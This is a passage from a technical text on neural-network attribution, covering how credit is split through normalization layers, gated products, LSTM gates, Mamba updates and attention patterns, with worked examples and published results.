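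Even so, the Shapley split's zero reference is unsuitable for normalization, which stretches even a very short vector to the standard length, as long as the vector is large compared with ε. Suppose the parts are (0.04, 0) and (3.96, 4), which again add up to (4, 4). Freezing gives the tiny first part 0.01 of the first coordinate. The Shapley split gives it 0.71, because on its own it would become (1.414, 0), but no model ever runs with a residual stream that consists of one tiny part.

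Integrated gradients from zero has a related problem. It agreed with the ratio rule for a neuron, but that proof works only for a function of a single sum. Here the path runs from zero to (4, 4), and the derivative is very large near zero because the divisor there is close to √ε. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the integral gives (3.31, −2.56) to the part (3, 0) and (−2.31, 3.56) to the part (1, 4). These credits add up to (1, 1), as they should, but their size grows without limit as ε shrinks, even though ε is there only to prevent division by zero. A typical residual stream would be a better reference for both methods, though the analyst would then have to decide how much of it belongs to each part.

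### Why gradient times input fails

The most obvious backward method is to take the full derivative of the normalization, including the derivative of the normalizer. A short argument shows why this cannot give a complete split. Without ε, RMSNorm ignores the overall scale of its input. Writing N for the normalizing step,

N(tx) = N(x) for every t > 0

Differentiating both sides with respect to t at t = 1 gives J(x)x = 0, where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of N at x. If x is a sum of parts xₖ, then

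Σₖ J(x)xₖ = J(x)x = 0

So the contributions sum to zero whatever the output is. In the example, the part (3, 0) gets (0.375, −0.375) and the part (1, 4) gets (−0.375, 0.375). Each number correctly gives the effect of a small increase in that part, but the sum gives the effect of scaling up all the parts together, which leaves the output unchanged.

| Method | Credit for (3, 0) | Credit for (1, 4) | Total |
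|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen normalizer | (0.75, 0) | (0.25, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Shapley split | (1.036, −0.186) | (−0.036, 1.186) | (1, 1) |
| Integrated gradients from zero | (3.31, −2.56) | (−2.31, 3.56) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (0.375, −0.375) | (−0.375, 0.375) | (0, 0) |
| Change when the part is removed | (0.657, −0.372) | (−0.414, 1) | (0.243, 0.628) |

*XAI for Transformers* proves the result with ε included. The backward step multiplies the total credit by 1 − Var/(ε + Var), where Var is the variance of the entries. With a variance of 16 and ε = 10⁻⁵, less than a millionth of the credit remains. GPT-2 applies its final normalization to the entire residual stream before computing the logits, so gradient times input over all component outputs at that point sums to almost zero, however large the logit is.

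That paper's remedy, called the LN-rule, treats the normalizer as a constant during the backward pass. In code, this means detaching the standard deviation so that no gradient flows through it. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* points out that the modified layer is linear and has the same output as before, so gradient times input on it is a valid LRP rule. The LN-rule is also the backward version of freezing the normalizer. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) use the rule to find circuits. Chen and colleagues freeze the final normalizer when they compute each component's contribution to a logit.

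The LN-rule also improved token rankings. *XAI for Transformers* started from a sentence of blanks, restored the words in order of their scores, and measured how quickly the classifier's probability for the correct class rose. On SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences, the area under the resulting curve was 0.847 for plain gradient times input. Freezing only the attention patterns raised it to 0.855, freezing only the normalizers to 0.907, and freezing both to 0.908. The LN-rule alone beat the attention rule alone on all nine datasets. This test depends only on the order of the tokens, so it shows that the full derivative ranks words poorly by importance, but it doesn't show that the frozen shares have the right sizes.

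### Normalization before or after the residual addition

Writing S for an attention layer or MLP, the two arrangements in use are

after the addition, as in BERT: x ← LayerNorm(x + S(x))

before the sublayer, as in GPT-2: x ← x + S(LayerNorm(x))

When normalization comes before the sublayer, it acts on a copy of the residual stream, so a head's output stays in the stream unchanged. Only the final normalization rescales that output on its direct path to the logits.

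When normalization comes after the addition, every sublayer rescales the whole stream, including all earlier parts. In the decomposition by Mickus and colleagues, the input embedding of a model with 24 sublayers is divided by the product of 24 normalizers and multiplied by 24 gains, while the output of the last MLP is normalized only once. They suggest that this difference affects each term's weight. By their measure, the input embedding accounts for only 0.045 of BERT's final output. They also warn that the terms are not independent, because the scaling factors depend on the size of the earlier representations.

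A frozen split is exact in either arrangement, but it holds many more normalizers fixed in BERT than in GPT-2, even for a part that reaches the output without passing through another attention layer or MLP. The collapse of gradient times input is also more widespread in BERT, because the whole stream is normalized after each addition. In GPT-2, credit can bypass the earlier normalizations along the residual stream, and only the final normalization affects all the credit.

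### When a frozen split predicts the effect of removal

Let r be the residual stream after centring, c one part of it, S the normalizer of r, and S′ the normalizer once c is gone. The change in the normalized vector caused by removing c then has two terms:

r/S − (r − c)/S′ = c/S − (S/S′ − 1)(r − c)/S

The first term is the frozen contribution of c, and the second is how much everything else grows when c is removed. For the part (3, 0) in the example, the terms are (0.75, 0) and (0.093, 0.372). Subtracting the second from the first gives the (0.657, −0.372) in the table.

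If ε is negligible, the ratio S/S′ is the length of r divided by the length of r − c, so anyone who has the parts can calculate it without rerunning the model. If c is at right angles to the rest of the stream and makes up 1% of the stream's squared length, removing it enlarges the other parts by 0.5%. The increase is 5.4% if c makes up 10%, and 41% if it makes up 50%. Removing a part that points in the same direction as the rest enlarges the others by more than this, while removing one that points in the opposite direction can shrink them.

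Most single components are small in this sense. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) replaced the value of one neuron at a time in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For the three neurons they examined most closely, the replacement changed the final normalizer by less than 1%.

A small change in the normalizer can still cause a large relative error, because the normalizer rescales every other contribution to the logit. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10, and removing it raises the other contributions by 2%. The frozen split predicts that the logit will fall by 0.5, but the remaining 9.5 grows by 0.19, so the logit falls by only 0.31. If the head contributed only 0.1, the same 2% increase would make the logit rise when the head is removed.

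The error is smaller for a difference between two logits than for a raw logit, which also includes any offset shared by all tokens. This offset doesn't affect the softmax output, but changing the normalizer rescales it too. In the indirect object task, the average logit difference in GPT-2 small is 3.56, so a 2% change in the normalizer shifts this difference by about 0.07.

The clearest case of one part dominating the norm occurs at the first token of a text. Heimersheim reports that the normalizer in GPT-2 varies little from one run to the next, except at the first position and at end-of-text tokens, where it is much larger. Baroni and colleagues traced most of the growth at the first position of GPT-2 Medium to attention in layer 3, which increases the vector's length from about 500 to 3,600. Without that contribution, the other parts at that position would come out of the next normalization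 about seven times as large, an effect that a split with a frozen normalizer does not show.

A normalizer that is stable across prompts may still change when a part is set to zero, since no ordinary prompt does that. Stability across prompts is better evidence that the normalizer will hold when the part is replaced with its value from another prompt, because the residual stream then stays close to its usual length.

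### Self-repair through the normalizer

Researchers often test a component by ablation, which means replacing its output with zero, with its average, or with its output on another prompt (resampling). The model's prediction frequently changes less than the component's direct contribution would suggest, because later parts of the model make up for the loss. This is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, expected later heads and MLPs to account for nearly all of it, but found that the final normalizer accounts for some. If no later component changes its output, the change in a logit is

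Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution

When an ablation reduces the norm of the residual stream, S/S′ is above 1 and the first term pushes the logit back up. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this is common because the output of a head that strongly supports the correct token tends to point in the same direction as the outputs of other components that support it.

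They tested a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the 2% of tokens to which the head contributed most. The ratio was above 1 on 90.66% of these tokens when they resampled the head's output, 98.75% when they replaced it with its average, and 100% when they set it to zero. Setting the output of another head in that layer to zero could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been supporting that token. Only the final normalization comes after attention in this model's last layer, so the normalizer must have caused the rise.

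Rushing and Nanda estimate that the normalizer makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They divided the repair by the head's direct effect on each token and limited the ratio to between 0 and 100%, because it was often extreme. They present the 30% as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement. Elsewhere they describe it as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity.

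Two later experiments separate the normalizer's effect from the rest of self-repair more cleanly. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over when the three main Name Mover heads are removed. Because of these backups, removing the Name Movers lowers the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Gong and colleagues ranked every head by how much more its ablation mattered after the Name Movers were removed, then repeated the test with all normalizers held at their original values.

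Freezing the normalizers did not remove the backup effect, so rescaling did not create it. The backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the growth of the other heads fell to slightly below zero on average. The probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head rose from 0.941 to 0.983. In this circuit, the backups therefore do most of the repair, and the changing normalizer also makes unrelated heads look more important.

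Ahmad and colleagues found an even smaller role for the normalizer, using a different intervention. Their models classified statements as true or false, and they moved one or two important neurons towards their values on a statement with the opposite answer. Some later neurons then switched from contributing against the correct answer to contributing towards it. Rescaling cannot explain this change of sign, because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number. In half the cases they checked, the normalizer would have pushed the effect in the wrong direction, and in the others it accounted for at most 4.5% of it.

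The 4.5% and 30% figures are compatible because Ahmad and colleagues replaced a signal with its opposite, which doesn't have to shorten the residual stream and sometimes lengthened it. They accept that deleting a component tends to shorten it, and recommend holding the normalizer fixed as a control when doing so. Rushing and Nanda likewise advise either freezing the normalizer during ablation or avoiding zero ablation. When an ablation is compared with a frozen split, holding the normalizer fixed also means that both leave out the same effect.

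### Models retrained without normalization

A more drastic test is to remove the normalizer from the model. Heimersheim replaced each normalizer in GPT-2 small with a constant, its average over a few prompts. Freezing in a decomposition instead keeps each token's own recorded value, so the output cannot change. Replacing all the normalizers at once broke the model beyond repair, so Heimersheim replaced them one at a time while continuing to train the model, with a separate constant for first and end-of-text tokens until near the end of training.

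About 500 million tokens of training were enough to remove the normalization. The best model without it had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same extra training but kept its normalization. On the Pile, a more varied collection, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim estimates that shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters would raise the loss by about 0.05.

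Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. Compared with models that had the same extra training, the loss on OpenWebText rose by 0.067 for the smallest model and by 0.014 to 0.025 for the others. Longer training did not eliminate the difference. On the Pile, the largest model's median loss stayed close to the original's, but its average rose to 130 because it had very high loss on a few sequences containing characters that OpenWebText lacks.

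Heimersheim takes the small loss as evidence that freezing the normalizer probably does not hide important behaviour. That inference is weak, because the original model may use its normalizer in ways that a model that has learned to work without one does not. Baroni and colleagues measured the error of freezing in the original GPT-2 small. For each attention head, they compared the frozen contribution to the correct token's logit with the exact change in that logit from subtracting the head's output just before the final normalization. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of the exact effect. It was 58% in the model that had extra training but kept normalization, and zero in the model without normalization, where the two calculations are necessarily the same.

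An error of 49% is large, but it is an average for single logits, taken over all heads and ordinary text. It does not measure how often freezing ranks the wrong head first. The error in a difference between two logits could be considerably smaller, for the reason given earlier.

Baroni and colleagues found that removing normalization did not improve attribution patching on 480 prompts from the indirect object task. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation with its value from another prompt. Researchers had suspected that normalization was a major source of its errors, because the derivative of normalization is zero for changes along the direction of the residual stream. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the errors probably come from the model's other nonlinear operations.

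They also found components that a frozen split would miss almost entirely. Confidence neurons, in the last MLP, write large vectors that move all logits by nearly the same amount, which has almost no direct effect on the probabilities. But these vectors lengthen the residual stream, so the final normalization shrinks the differences between the logits and makes the model less certain. The part (3, 0) in the earlier example acts the same way on anything that depends only on the second coordinate.

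Replacing three such neurons with their averages increased the loss of the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect on the version without normalization. That version's predictions were also more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 for the original. A frozen split attributes almost none of the difference between any two logits to these neurons, so an analyst also has to compute S/S′ for each neuron to find them.

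## Dividing credit for a product

A normalized vector is the product of the centred vector and 1/σ, and freezing the normalizer gives all the credit for this product to the centred vector. Many other operations also multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. In an LSTM, a gate between 0 and 1 multiplies a signal to control how much of it enters the memory. An attention head multiplies each value by an attention weight. In the gated MLPs of models such as Llama 3.1, one projection of the normalized vector passes through an activation function and then multiplies a second projection entry by entry.

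A gate g multiplies a signal s to give the output gs. With zero as the reference, neither factor produces any output alone, so the interaction term is gs − 0 − 0 + 0 = gs, which is the entire output. Any two shares that add up to gs satisfy completeness.

### Rules for a gate and a signal

The signal-takes-all rule, which Leila Arras and three co-authors proposed for LSTMs in 2017, gives the whole product to the signal s and nothing to the gate g. The equal split, also called the half rule, gives each factor gs/2. A proportional rule gives the gate the fraction g/(g + s) and the signal the fraction s/(g + s), and a variant uses the absolute values of g and s. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) attributes the proportional rule to work on machine translation and to *RUDDER* (2018), a method that traces a delayed reward back to the actions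 that led to it. The equal split also comes from RUDDER.

Suppose the gate is 0.9 and the signal is −0.5, so the product is −0.45.

| Rule | Credit for the gate | Credit for the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-takes-all | 0 | −0.450 |
| Equal split | −0.225 | −0.225 |
| Proportional | −1.013 | 0.563 |
| Proportional, absolute values | −0.289 | −0.161 |

The proportional rule gives the signal positive credit even though the signal made the product negative. Its credits also grow without limit as g + s approaches zero. Using absolute values fixes both problems, but the rule still compares the sizes of two quantities that have no common unit. If a network stored the signal at ten times the scale and later weights divided by ten, it would compute the same function, but the gate's share under the absolute-value rule would fall from 64% to 15%.

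*GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis* (2023) nevertheless uses absolute values to divide credit in a network that computes attention weights by multiplying a signal branch and a gate branch. It argues that signal-takes-all would misdescribe the network because both branches help determine the weight. To make the branches' sizes comparable, it uses their values after the activation functions, since the values before activation are unbounded.

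### Reasons to give the gate nothing

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) justifies signal-takes-all by what gates are for. The LSTM's designers meant gates to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves.

They add a mathematical argument based on deep Taylor decomposition, which approximates a unit's credit by expanding it around a nearby point where the credit is zero. Let the gate be sigmoid(u) and the signal tanh(v). The sigmoid never reaches zero, so the product is zero only where v = 0, and the nearest such point leaves u unchanged. In the first-order expansion around that point, the gate's term contains the factor tanh(0) = 0 and vanishes, leaving only the signal's term. This term equals the full product if the signal uses ReLU or no activation function, but not if it uses tanh, which levels off for large inputs.

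This reasoning holds only if the gate is never zero. Attention weights meet this condition because softmax outputs are always positive. The gate in Llama's MLPs does not, because it uses SiLU, which is z times the sigmoid of z and equals zero at z = 0. Either factor can therefore make the product zero. The nearest zero may come from the gate, in which case the same expansion would assign no credit to the signal.

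Signal-takes-all is also easy to compute. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* proves that gradient times input follows this rule when the gate is detached. When the gate is the attention weight, detaching it is the same as freezing the attention pattern.

### Comparisons on LSTM gates

Arras, Osman and colleagues tested the rules on LSTMs with a single memory cell, which they trained to add or subtract two numbers. Every position in a sequence held a random number, but the two numbers to add or subtract arrived through a separate input channel. A good explanation should credit only those two positions, in proportion to their numbers. For subtraction, the credit for the second number should fall as the number rises, giving a correlation of −1 between them. They averaged the results over 50 trained networks per task.

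| Rule | Addition: correlation with each number | Addition: credit on the two positions | Subtraction: correlation with each number | Subtraction: credit on the two positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-takes-all | 1.000, 1.000 | 99.95% | 0.985, −0.993 | 99.3% |
| Equal split | 0.290, 0.515 | 54.1% | 0.077, −0.289 | 42.3% |
| Proportional | 0.008, 0.101 | 18.1% | 0.031, −0.084 | 15.0% |
| Proportional, absolute values | 0.070, 0.124 | 18.0% | 0.012, −0.230 | 15.1% |

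Contextual decomposition, the method by Murdoch and colleagues that averages over orders, was nearly perfect on addition but failed on subtraction, where its correlations were −0.259 and −0.500. Arras and colleagues suspect that the method approximates the gates poorly when they are almost fully open or closed.

They also removed up to three words from movie reviews, starting with those given the most credit for the correct class, and measured how far a classifier's accuracy fell. On a scale where random removal scores 0 and choosing words by their measured effect on the class probability scores 100, signal-takes-all scored 97, the proportional rule 15, its absolute-value variant −1 and the equal split −3.

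The differences are large, but the arithmetic test favors signal-takes-all. In such a small network the numbers have to enter through the signal, so a rule that ignores the gate misses none of their contribution. Arras and colleagues report that the rule did worse on LSTMs with more memory cells, and suggest that those networks may also store the numbers in their gates.

Other researchers adopted the rule for similar reasons. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) treats gates as weights that vary across time steps and gives them no credit. This followed an earlier report that LRP works poorly on LSTMs when gates receive credit. With this change, LRP and DeepLIFT were the best of the methods tested at finding the noun that determines whether a verb is singular or plural.

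### Information that acts through the gate

A second experiment in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* shows what signal-takes-all can miss. An agent moves along a line and collects coins, but coins count only after it picks up a moneybag. The agent receives the whole reward at the end. The researchers trained an LSTM to predict this reward from the sequence of events and traced its prediction back to those events.

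Signal-takes-all credited the coins and gave nothing to the moneybag. The LSTM stored the fact that the agent held the bag and used it to open the gate of a coin counter, so the bag affected the prediction only through that gate. The equal split and the proportional rule both credited the bag and the moves that led to it, but they lost a small amount of credit, which remained at the gate of the first time step.

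*RUDDER* had warned that a network may use its gates even though they receive no credit. The S-Inhibition heads in the indirect object task are a similar case, since they act through the attention pattern.

The two sets of results are compatible because the gates carried little information about the numbers in the arithmetic task, but in the coin game a gate carried the information that decided whether coins counted. An analyst who doesn't know which case applies can run both rules. If the rules give an event different amounts of credit, its effect probably passes through a gate.

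### Why gradient times input counts a product twice

The derivative of the product gs with respect to g is s, and the derivative with respect to s is g. Gradient times input therefore assigns gs to each factor, for a total of 2gs. Each value correctly measures how much the product falls when that factor is set to zero, but adding the two values counts the product twice.

The collapse of gradient times input at normalization has the same explanation. If multiplying all inputs by t multiplies the output by tᵏ, then

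Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = k · f(x)

Normalization without ε has k = 0, so the credits sum to zero. Linear maps and ReLU without biases have k = 1, so the credits sum to the output. A product of two factors has k = 2, and a product of three has k = 3.

Each neuron in a gated MLP computes SiLU(z)·u, where z and u are both projections of the same vector x. The tangent line is not complete for SiLU either, so the overcount varies with z. The total credit is 2.27 times the neuron's output at z = 1 and 1.27 times at z = −1. The ratio rule holds SiLU's sigmoid fixed, which makes the total exactly twice the output. The half rule then halves the credit at the product and restores completeness. In code, the half rule replaces p = gs with p/2 plus a detached copy of p/2, which leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient.

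Without the half rule, credit doubles at each gated MLP, so a path through ten of them receives 1,024 times the correct amount. A path that bypasses them along the residual stream keeps its original credit, so the overcount changes the ranking of paths as well as the total. Relevance patching, the circuit-finding method in *RelP*, uses the half rule for this reason.

The same error has affected LSTM comparisons. According to Arras and colleagues, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* tested LRP on recurrent networks using ordinary gradients at the products. This violates conservation, so they consider those results inconclusive.

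The rules also divide credit differently between tokens that feed both factors. Suppose token A adds 1 to the gate and 3 to the signal, and token B adds 2 to the gate and 1 to the signal. With no activation function on the gate, the output is 3 × 4 = 12. Gradient times input gives A 13 and B 11, a total of 24. The half rule gives them 6.5 and 5.5, while signal-takes-all gives them 9 and 3.

Here the half rule matches the Shapley split between the tokens. A alone would produce 1 × 3 = 3 and B alone 2 × 1 = 2, which leaves an interaction of 7, and both methods give each token half of it. Signal-takes-all instead gives A the 6 from B's gate and A's signal, and B the 1 from A's gate and B's signal.

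### What the axioms determine

Sun and Sundararajan prove that, for products like these, a short list of axioms leaves only one complete method. Their theorem covers the class of functions, described earlier, on which the Shapley split and integrated gradients always agree. Each is the sum of a multilinear function, such as gs, and an additive one, such as g² + s². Two of the axioms already appeared among those for the Shapley value: the dummy axiom, and the condition that credits add when functions do, here called additivity. The other three are:

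- Conditional nonnegativity. If the function never falls as a variable rises, an increase in that variable cannot get negative credit.
- Affine scale invariance. Changing a variable's unit or its zero point does not change any credit.
- Anonymity. Relabelling the variables only relabels the credits.

The proof first uses additivity and conditional nonnegativity to show that the credits are linear in the function, so the credits for single products determine all the others. With the dummy axiom added, the method must be a weighted average over the orders in which the variables can change from their reference values to their actual ones. Affine scale invariance requires the weights to be the same for every pair of reference and actual values. Anonymity then gives all orders equal weight, which results in the Shapley split.

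For a product gs with reference values g₀ and s₀, the result is

credit for g = (g − g₀)(s₀ + s)/2

credit for s = (s − s₀)(g₀ + g)/2

Each factor's credit is its change from its reference value times the average of the other factor's reference and actual values. When both reference values are zero, the two factors get equal credit.

A procurement example shows how the unique method differs from partial derivatives. A firm's spending is the amount it buys times the unit price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86. Multiplying each change by the partial derivative at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, a total of 130.5. The unique method assigns 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86. Sun and Sundararajan also give an algorithm whose running time grows with the square of the number of factors,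 so a long product doesn't require a calculation for every subset.

The other rules for a gate each violate at least one axiom that the equal split satisfies. Proportional shares violate affine scale invariance, as the change of scale in the signal showed. Signal-takes-all violates only anonymity. It is the telescoping sum with the gate first, in which the gate adds nothing while the signal is zero and the signal then adds the whole product. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (Moehle, Boyd and Ang, 2021) offers the intuition that two features which achieve nothing alone should share equally what they achieve together. Anyone who thinks a gate and a signal have different roles has a reason to reject both that intuition and anonymity.

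Choosing between the rules can also be described as choosing a reference value for the gate. If the reference is the gate's actual value, the formula gives the signal all the credit, so signal-takes-all is the unique method with the gate frozen. Zero is a questionable reference for a sigmoid gate, which is half open when its input is zero. With g₀ = ½ in the earlier example, the gate gets −0.10 and the signal −0.35, which is between the equal split and signal-takes-all. The equal split divides credit as if the gate would be closed without its input, which may be part of why it did so badly on LSTMs.

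The five axioms do not determine a unique split for any function outside the class, because the Shapley split and integrated gradients both satisfy them there but can disagree, as they do for x₁¹⁰⁰x₂. A gated neuron is also outside the class when the analyst traces it back to tokens, because the gate applies a curved function to a sum of their contributions. The theorem therefore supports the equal split between the two factors, but does not determine how to divide the gate's half among the tokens.

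### Three factors and their grouping

Networks usually compute a product of three factors as two multiplications, and a local rule divides the credit at each one. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* that if the rule splits credit equally, each factor's share depends on how the factors are grouped. For (ab)c, the rule gives half the credit to c and half to ab, which a and b split equally, so a, b and c get ¼, ¼ and ½. For a(bc), they get ½, ¼ and ¼. The Shapley split of the whole product from a zero reference gives each factor a third.

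The function is the same in all three cases, so moving a pair of brackets in the code changes the explanation without changing the model. Sun and Sundararajan's theorem singles out the split into thirds, but applying its two-factor result twice does not produce that split.

Xiong and colleagues looked for a local rule that avoids this. They considered factors a and b greater than 1 and a rule that gives a the share w(a, b) and b the rest, where w is continuous and depends only on the two values. They also required symmetry, so that swapping the factors swaps their shares. Only one such rule gives the same credits for every grouping:

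w(a, b) = log a / (log a + log b)

The proof starts with a product of N copies of the same number t. For any two neighbouring copies, some grouping multiplies them directly, and symmetry gives them equal credit in that grouping. Because credit must not depend on the grouping, neighbours always have equal credit, so each copy gets 1/N of the total.

The first m copies multiply to a = tᵐ, and the remaining n copies multiply to b = tⁿ. When a and b are then multiplied, a must receive m/(m + n) of the credit, which equals log a/(log a + log b). Every pair of factors whose logarithms have a rational ratio can be written this way, and continuity extends the formula to all other pairs.

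Conversely, the logarithmic rule gives the same shares for any grouping, because the logarithm of each intermediate product cancels. For the factors 2, 4 and 8, the shares are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The equal Shapley shares of 1/3 do not contradict the theorem, since a rule that assigns them must take all three factors into account at once.

### Why logarithms do not help with activations

Activations are often zero or negative, and the logarithm is undefined for those values. Even for positive factors, the rule fails when their product is 1, because the denominator log a + log b is then zero. When the product is close to 1, the shares become huge. For example, the factors 2 and 0.51 get 35 and −34 times the output.

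The rule has another odd consequence when factors lie between 0 and 1, as gates and attention weights do. If a gate is 0.1 and the signal is 0.9, the rule gives the gate 96% of the credit for the product, even though the gate is almost closed and blocks most of the signal.

Xiong and colleagues therefore argue for signal-takes-all on different grounds. They study hyperbolic networks, which represent data in a curved space and repeatedly multiply a vector by a number that depends on the vector's length. Two standard coordinate systems describe this space. A particular step takes one multiplication in the first system and two in the second, and Xiong and colleagues require the explanation to be the same in both.

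Signal-takes-all leaves each coordinate's credit unchanged, however many multiplications there are. This version of the half rule leaves half the credit with the coordinates and assigns the other half to the number that multiplies them, then divides that second half among the coordinates in proportion to their squares. If the vector is (¼, ¼) and the incoming credit is (1, 0), the half rule gives (¾, ¼) after one multiplication and (⅝, ⅜) after two.

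They then consider all rules that leave a fixed fraction η of the credit with the vector at each multiplication. After m multiplications the fraction left is ηᵐ, which is independent of m only if η is 0 or 1. A second requirement is that the credit stay unchanged in the limit where the curvature of the space goes to zero, since the multiplication then leaves the vector unchanged. Only η = 1, which is signal-takes-all, satisfies both requirements.

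RMSNorm also multiplies a vector by a number that depends on the vector's length, so the first requirement supports freezing the normalizer. The argument is weaker for LSTM gates and gated MLPs, where each coordinate has its own multiplier, which can carry separate information, as did the gate that opened after the agent found the moneybag.

Xiong and colleagues' experiments only partly favour their signal-takes-all rule. They measured how far the predicted class's probability fell when they removed the inputs with the most credit. On handwritten digits, the average fall was 0.670 for signal-takes-all and 0.562 for the half rule. On recordings from electrodes in the brain, the falls were almost equal, at 0.313 and 0.310. On small colour photographs they were 0.637 and 0.588, but removing pixels at random produced a larger fall than either rule, 0.664. When they kept only the pixels with the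 most credit, signal-takes-all preserved the photograph classifier's prediction much better than the half rule or random choice.

### A direct rule for three factors

*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) avoids the grouping problem by dividing the credit for a three-factor product in one step. The paper studies VMamba, an image classifier that reads an image as a set of sequences and updates a memory at each position. The input enters the memory as τBu, where u is the content, τ sets the size of the update and B determines how the content enters the memory. All three depend on the image. An earlier method, MambaLRP, treats τ and B as constants, so u gets all the credit.

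For a product abc, write Δa for the change in a from its reference value a₀, and likewise for b and c. Kakati and Puhan give a the credit

b₀c₀Δa + ½c₀ΔaΔb + ½b₀ΔaΔc + ⅓ΔaΔbΔc

The credits for b and c follow the same pattern. Each factor gets the effect of its own change, half of its interaction with each other factor and a third of the interaction among all three. This is the Shapley split for the product. It is also the average of the equal splits over the three groupings (ab)c, (bc)a and (ca)b. When all three reference values are zero, each factor gets a third of the product. The Shapley guarantee applies to this one product and does not extend to the whole network.

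They compared the direct rule with alternatives on 1,000 images. Using a single grouping changed the map of pixel credits only slightly. The rank correlation with the direct rule was between 0.995 and 0.997, and the relative distance between the maps was 5 to 6%. Changing the factors in a fixed order had a larger effect, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.85 and distances of 43% and 37% for the two orders. All these variants were complete, but when they dropped the interaction terms, the credits added up to −0.7% of the correct total. The small effect of grouping may be specific to this architecture, since τ and B are themselves computed from u and much of the credit returns to the same place.

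The reference image mattered far more. Kakati and Puhan compared the map for a reference of uniform mean colour with maps for other references:

| Reference | Average change in the class logit | Rank correlation with the mean-colour map |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 8.944 | 1.000 |
| Black | 8.928 | 0.109 |
| White | 8.983 | 0.216 |
| Strongly blurred image | 8.529 | 0.298 |
| Random noise | 8.945 | 0.264 |
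| Average over four noise images | 8.945 | 0.386 |

The black and mean-colour references leave almost the same total to divide, but the resulting maps rank the pixels very differently. At least in this model, choosing the reference carefully instead of accepting a default therefore matters more than choosing between thirds and quarters.

To test the maps, Kakati and Puhan replaced pixels with the mean colour, once from most to least important and once in the opposite order. They measured the gap between the two resulting curves of the class logit. On 1,000 new images, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 against MambaLRP's 3.88 for the smaller VMamba model, and 3.81 against 3.72 for the larger one. MambaLIFT's advantage almost disappeared when they used blurred pixels instead of the mean colour.

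The product rule alone cannot explain MambaLIFT's advantage. On the images used for tuning, MambaLIFT's best score was 4.10 with noise references but 3.83 with the mean-colour reference, slightly below MambaLRP's best of 3.85. The methods also differ at layer normalization, where MambaLIFT splits credit between the centred vector and 1/σ while MambaLRP freezes the normalizer.

Kakati and Puhan also reset individual quantities to their reference values and compared the resulting change in the logit with the credit those quantities had received. With noise references, the rank correlation was 0.29 for the content u and −0.09 for τ, B and C reset together, where C is a third gate-like quantity that controls how the model reads its memory. For very small changes to the image, credit and effect agreed to within 0.14%. Larger changes bring in the interactions. Resetting one factor of a product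 removes all of its interactions with the other factors, but the rule had credited it with only a half or a third of them.

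## Carrying the parts through attention scores and softmax

An attention head contains two products, queries times keys and attention weights times values, with a softmax between them. The most common rule avoids splitting the first product and the softmax by freezing the attention weights, so each part gets credit only through the values.

### Freezing the attention pattern

Let xⱼ be the normalized vector at position j, and let W_V and W_O be the head's value and output matrices. Without biases, the head's output at position i is

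Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

With the attention weights Aᵢⱼ frozen, the head's output is a linear function of the vectors xⱼ, so the split is exact. But it credits each part only for what it contributes to the values, and leaves out any effect the part had on where the head attends by changing the query or the key.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) accepted this gap when they introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing*. They replaced a model's MLPs with a transcoder, a separately trained network that imitates the MLPs using features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. The nodes of an attribution graph include these features, and the edges are their direct effects on one another. Ameisen and colleagues froze the attention patterns and normalizers, so the input to each feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

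One of their prompts was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model continued with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the answer, but almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts mainly through the attention patterns, which the graph does not explain.

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this gap had made the graphs useless for many prompts. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended. The graph had a strong edge from the "B" in the list of options to the "B" in the answer. That edge is accurate, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to B instead of A or C.

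The gap is even clearer in a pair of prompts about the colour of a banana, where the model answered "Yes" to yellow and "No" to red. In both cases the features behind the answer received strong input from the "banana" token, and the differences between the source features did not explain the different answers. The answers differed because different heads carried the input. One set attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and another set when it did not. When Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

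### A score is a sum over pairs

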